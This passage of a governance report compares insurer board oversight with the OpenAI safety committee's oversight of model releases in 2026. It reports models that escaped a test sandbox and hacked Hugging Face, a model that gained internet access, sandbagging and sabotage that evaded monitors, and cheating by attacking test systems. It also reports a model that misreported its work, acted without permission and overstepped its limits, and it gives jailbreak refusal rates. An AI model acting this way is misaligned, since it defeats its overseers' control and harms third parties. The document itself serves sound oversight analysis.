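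Equitable's board approved the disputed method even though some members did not know what it was, so a duty to approve would not have saved the company. Rules about who reports to the board might have helped more. Bernardino wrote in *Learning lessons from Solvency II*, when he chaired EIOPA, that an insurer's control functions should now be independent of each other and that the risk management function should have direct access to the board. Under such rules, Ranson could hardly have supplied both the strategy and the actuarial advice on it, and someone at HIH could have taken the bad news to the directors without going through Williams. Supervisors can also check reporting lines much more reliably than the quality of directors' questions.

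These rules also have limits. Equitable had a separate appointed actuary by August 1998, but he defended the same policy. The directors then had the two figures they needed, but both came from people committed to the same legal argument.

### Whether more rules would help

Insurers reasonably object to further prescriptive rules because the ORSA is supposed to be their own assessment. If supervisors list the scenarios and questions, directors will work through the list, and a company that insures racehorses will run the same tests as one that insures ships. EIOPA's draft guidelines drew related objections in 2014.

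Supervisors partly agree with the insurers. The PRA called the ORSA "a firm's own framework" and left insurers to decide which parts of its feedback were relevant to them. Zweimueller told insurers to make the assessment their own, and Bernardino wrote that good governance is not a "tick-box exercise". EIOPA's findings also support the insurers, because some companies relied on the standard formula, the most detailed prescription in Solvency II, when they should have been thinking about their own risks.

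But because insurers could choose their own methods, some ran reverse stress tests in which nothing failed, and insurers with comparable exposures reached different conclusions about climate risk. An insurer can design a test that it will pass, and its directors may have nothing to compare the test with.

Supervisors could leave the choice of scenarios to insurers and still require some basic checks. They could ask every board to compare last year's projections with the results, identify the assumption that, if wrong, would reverse the conclusion, and record any disagreement among the specialists. Equitable's board would then have had to discuss the legal argument behind the £100 million reserve, and HIH's would have had to look at what its old policies had cost. Each insurer would still decide which risks matter most to its business, so the assessment would remain its own. The checks would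 add some paperwork, and a determined chief executive could still give misleading answers, but there would be a written record of them.

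## What AI companies' boards have done with safety conclusions

A committee of OpenAI's directors can stop the company from releasing a model. Its chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Later that year, OpenAI paused some of its training, released a model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and shelved that model's successor. Executives and safety specialists explained those decisions in public, but they didn't say what the directors had asked or whether the answers changed anything.

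### From the board of 2023 to a safety committee

In 2023, the board of a non-profit controlled all of OpenAI. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to resign. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of the three, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell whether those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who had since become chair, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both statements could be true, since a badly informed board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer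 trusts him. If Toner is right, the board lacked the information to judge the company's safety work, even though it had the authority to remove the chief executive.

OpenAI then formed a Safety and Security Committee under Taylor (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year OpenAI made the committee independent, with Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

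### The committee's powers

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who criticised the restructuring. One concession lets OpenAI's safety and security committee require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Another requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. American banks had no such rule before 2008, and their expert directors may have taken more risk because they served shareholders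 well.

The rule is hard for directors to apply when they must consider investors in their other decisions. In September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Two directors who joined both boards that summer run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

The committee also has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore can't tell which actions the right covers, or whether the committee must approve each release or can only object to one. If it can only object, a release goes ahead while directors are busy or unsure, rather than waiting for their decision.

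OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano will join its board and the committee, where he will be the second technical specialist. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a research organisation in the same field. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He will observe the corporation's board without a vote, so he appears to fill the place that the attorneys general wanted for a second director who serves only the Foundation.

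### A different board for Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, rather than the committee in America, responsible for overseeing systemic risk under the EU Code. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU. The framework does not name these directors or describe their qualifications. Unlike the directors of an Irish insurer, they do not need a regulator's approval to take up the post.

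The document also doesn't explain whether the Irish directors see each Model Report, or whether they could keep a model off the European market. A director who doubted the result of a biology test could presumably ask the company's specialists about it. But the framework has no procedure for taking an unresolved doubt to Kolter's committee, which can halt the release, and the Code allows this arrangement.

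### Who signs off on a model

At OpenAI, evaluators and an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group do the initial work. Under the company's April 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the panel makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. An executive therefore decides by default, but the directors can intervene.

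The Frontier Governance Framework covers some of the same topics to satisfy the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and it refers readers to the older policy for how the company decides on deployment. It gives Kolter's committee only one task, which is to receive material changes to the framework. The company also presents these changes to the Irish board "for oversight". The framework does not mention a vote, whereas an insurer's board should approve the ORSA policy.

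Who can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but describes that framework as a weakened version of the older policy. The older policy gives the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In the newer framework, the group's recommendations only inform the company's reasons for accepting a risk. OpenAI says the older policy is still the foundation of its approach.

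The table compares OpenAI's published arrangements with the four responsibilities in the Code. The public framework is a summary, so the version sent to the AI Office may fill some of the gaps.

| Responsibility under the Code | Who has it at OpenAI | What the public framework does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The Irish subsidiary's board for EU purposes; the Foundation's committee for all of OpenAI | Whether either body receives each Model Report |
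| Ownership | The company's leadership, which accepts or rejects recommendations | Which executive answers for each risk |
| Support and monitoring | The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and advises | Whether its members are free of research and product duties |
| Assurance | Lawyers and compliance staff, who review whether the company follows the framework | Whether an internal auditor reports to directors |

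OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by Kolter's committee, so the wording allows for conclusions that neither body sees.

Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a model. Before deploying it, they had to send their decision, the underlying report and any expert feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Directors would have had the documents in time to object, but the policy did not require any of them to reply.

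### Two formal delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's directors have affected a release is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. In many other cases, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, who quote the transcript, find this encouraging.

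Asking for data is a good use of a board's limited knowledge. A director can ask for the results of a test missing from the slides without having to prove that the model is dangerous, as in Aghion and Tirole's footnote on harmful projects.

But in his testimony, Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why, or whether the extra time led anyone to change a test, a safeguard or a conclusion. If the evaluators used that time just to finish their paperwork, the committee was only enforcing a procedure. It is also hard to tell whether two formal requests are many or few without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. Kolter spoke under oath, but as a director of an organisation that was defending itself in court.

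### The July incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs. In late June, they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July an internal server crashed, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, does not know whether anyone told the committee before the attack.

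The stockholder who sued Blue Bell's directors raised a similar question. A committee that hears about safety mainly before major releases could easily miss a failure during internal testing, when no release is due. OpenAI has since begun to treat the risks of internal testing and release more alike, and now requires a safety review before its own employees can use a model.

After the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, which also involved outside advisers. OpenAI later published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, both outside research organisations, published their own investigation, so the directors had at least one account that the company's staff had not written.

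The company also slowed its research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it paused training the latest models it intended to release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

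OpenAI reports that these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Under the EU Code, the management body is supposed to oversee such trade-offs between safety work and research, but OpenAI's account of the pause does not mention the committee or the board.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters. Glaese said that teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her explanation does not establish who made the rule. At the same time, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules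 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A second, shorter emergency came on 20 September, when a model in training got limited access to the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's network settings. The company halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post. It has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

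Under rules that OpenAI described in August, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No committee can decide that quickly, so directors can influence such a decision only in advance, by asking who has the authority to stop a run and whether anyone would suffer for stopping one needlessly. They can also ask afterwards how often staff let a run continue after an alarm.

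### Releasing a model rated Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion.

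OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and Glaese briefed reporters on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published the same day, concluded that the company's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

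OpenAI followed good practice by defining the Critical level well before it had a model that might reach it, but the Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain criticise it for rating Astra Critical without having done so. Directors could therefore check the rating against a written threshold, but had no similar standard for the safeguards. Unlike the imaginary Irish insurer's directors, who had set their capital limit in advance, OpenAI's directors would have had to decide how much protection was enough while the company was waiting to launch.

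Even so, the published results give a director plenty to ask about. In one set of tests, people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 59%. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% still got past this first layer of protection. If each attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 20 times would probably get through at least once:

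1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the model's refusals, including software that looks for misuse and can block it. The calculation still gives a director reason to ask how well those safeguards work against someone who keeps trying. She can ask this without knowing anything about cybersecurity, though she would need some knowledge of it to judge the answer.

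Another test gave models the chance to cheat on a very hard task by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. The post does not give the number of runs, which affects how high Astra's true rate could still be. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 10% with no attempts in 30 runs, and about 1% with none in 300.

Third, a director could ask which of the reassuring results depend on monitors that Astra can evade, and whether anyone has confirmed those results by another method. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the release that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor (*Safety overview*, 2026). When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI says these conditions were artificial and that Astra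 breaks safety rules less often overall.

Neither September post mentions directors. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leaders should have briefed the committee on the safety evaluations before a release of this size. The posts don't show whether that briefing took place, whether the committee formally approved the launch, or whether any of its members raised any questions.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

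On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal article. In tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe.

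Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that respect but had got worse in others. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes, and companies usually prefer to have something to show at such events.

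The decision is good evidence that an unfavourable finding by OpenAI's specialists can stop a commercially valuable product, but much weaker evidence about the board. The reports attribute the decision to the company, and Jain explained it, but they do not mention whether the directors took part. The directors may also have had nothing to challenge, because the specialists had already found the model inadequate. Directors make the most difference when the specialists are satisfied and shouldn't be, so the release of GPT-6 Astra would be a better test of the committee if the public knew what the committee had done.

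| Decision in 2026 | Who explained it in public | Directors' part, according to the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays of models (reported in May; dates unknown) | Kolter, the committee's chair | The committee requested them |
| Training pause after the July incident | Glaese and Pachocki | None mentioned, though the committee oversaw the investigation |
| Restart of the largest training run, 28 August | The company | None mentioned |
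| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The company; Glaese explained the Critical rating | None mentioned |
| Halt of 11 days from 20 September | The company | None mentioned |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Jain | None mentioned |

Companies seldom publish what happens in their boardrooms, so directors may have been active even where the last column is empty. These posts would not show whether a committee asked good questions about Astra.

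### Why OpenAI's directors might manage it

On paper, OpenAI's committee is stronger than anything the EU Code requires. It can stop a release, its chair does not sit on the corporation's board, and a law firm or regulator asking how it uses its powers can cite written agreements with two attorneys general. Two of its members could also read a full evaluation and notice a bad method. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and he has spent years studying how to tell whether a model is doing what people want.

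His expertise also differs from that of the expert bank directors, who understood how to make money from complicated products. He has worked mainly on what can go wrong with AI. He has helped develop some of the methods OpenAI uses to train its models, so he may share some of its specialists' assumptions, but he is well placed to recognise them as assumptions.

OpenAI's committee doesn't have to win a technical argument to ask for a delay. A delay does less harm than a bad launch and can be reversed. If Kolter and his colleagues ask for another week of testing and the result is reassuring, OpenAI has lost only a week. Experience suggests management will accept such requests, since Kolter met no resistance and the company has slowed itself down several times at considerable cost.

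Outside evidence can make directors less dependent on their own staff. For example, when METR and Redwood investigated the July incident, the committee could compare their findings with the company's report and ask about any differences.

### Why they might not

The committee's members are part-time, and most of what they know still comes from briefings by the company leaders they oversee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the corporation, although it had hired staff to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization", which does not fit a body with a veto over dangerous releases. A board committee set up under the White House Accord could have the same weakness if it had no staff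 to check what it is told.

The workload is heavy for a handful of people with other jobs. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security issues, including help with weapons and chatbots that could harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). In the eight weeks from 7 August 2026, it would have had to follow a Critical rating, a new monitoring system, the restart of a major training run, a release, a second emergency and a cancelled launch. A member who wanted to read the raw results of the Astra tests would have had less than four weeks to do so between the first warning and the release, while the company was still changing the safeguards.

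Directors will not always get a second opinion from outside evaluators. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts. If it decides case by case whether to do so, management can influence whether directors hear that second opinion. Under METR's example framework, by contrast, a company promises to give independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including its written reasoning, for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe.

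Commercial pressure is harder to see because nobody has to give an order. Everyone at the company knows what a delay costs and when the next conference is. OpenAI also reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The corporation's directors are not allowed to weigh commercial interests in a safety decision, but they will also prepare the sale, and only they can know whether they have set it aside. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that commercial pressure does not always determine the decision. It is less clear what would happen if the tests were ambiguous and the specialists disagreed.

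The methods for assessing AI risk may be the biggest obstacle. An actuary can be wrong about next year's storms, but directors know roughly how actuaries estimate them. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and has only early ideas about how to test for it before a release. Its tiers for loss of control, apart from those on AI systems that improve themselves, may also change substantially. METR had a similar difficulty with its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. When specialists have not settled how to measure a danger, a director may ask the right question and get an honest answer that nobody present can evaluate.

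The company partly allows for this. It treats a test result as the least a model can do, because users may later get more out of the model. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may act as if the model had, as it did with Astra in August. Directors can then ask what the tests failed to rule out, which is easier to discuss than whether the model is safe. But the rule works only for dangers that someone has defined.

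OpenAI could describe what its directors do in the annual report on its mission that the corporation must publish under its agreements with the attorneys general. The first report was due soon after October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants it to include when the committee used its authority, what staff and money the committee has, and what it knew before the July incident. The number of releases the committee has reviewed would be particularly useful, along with the number in which its questions led someone to change a test, a safeguard or a launch date.
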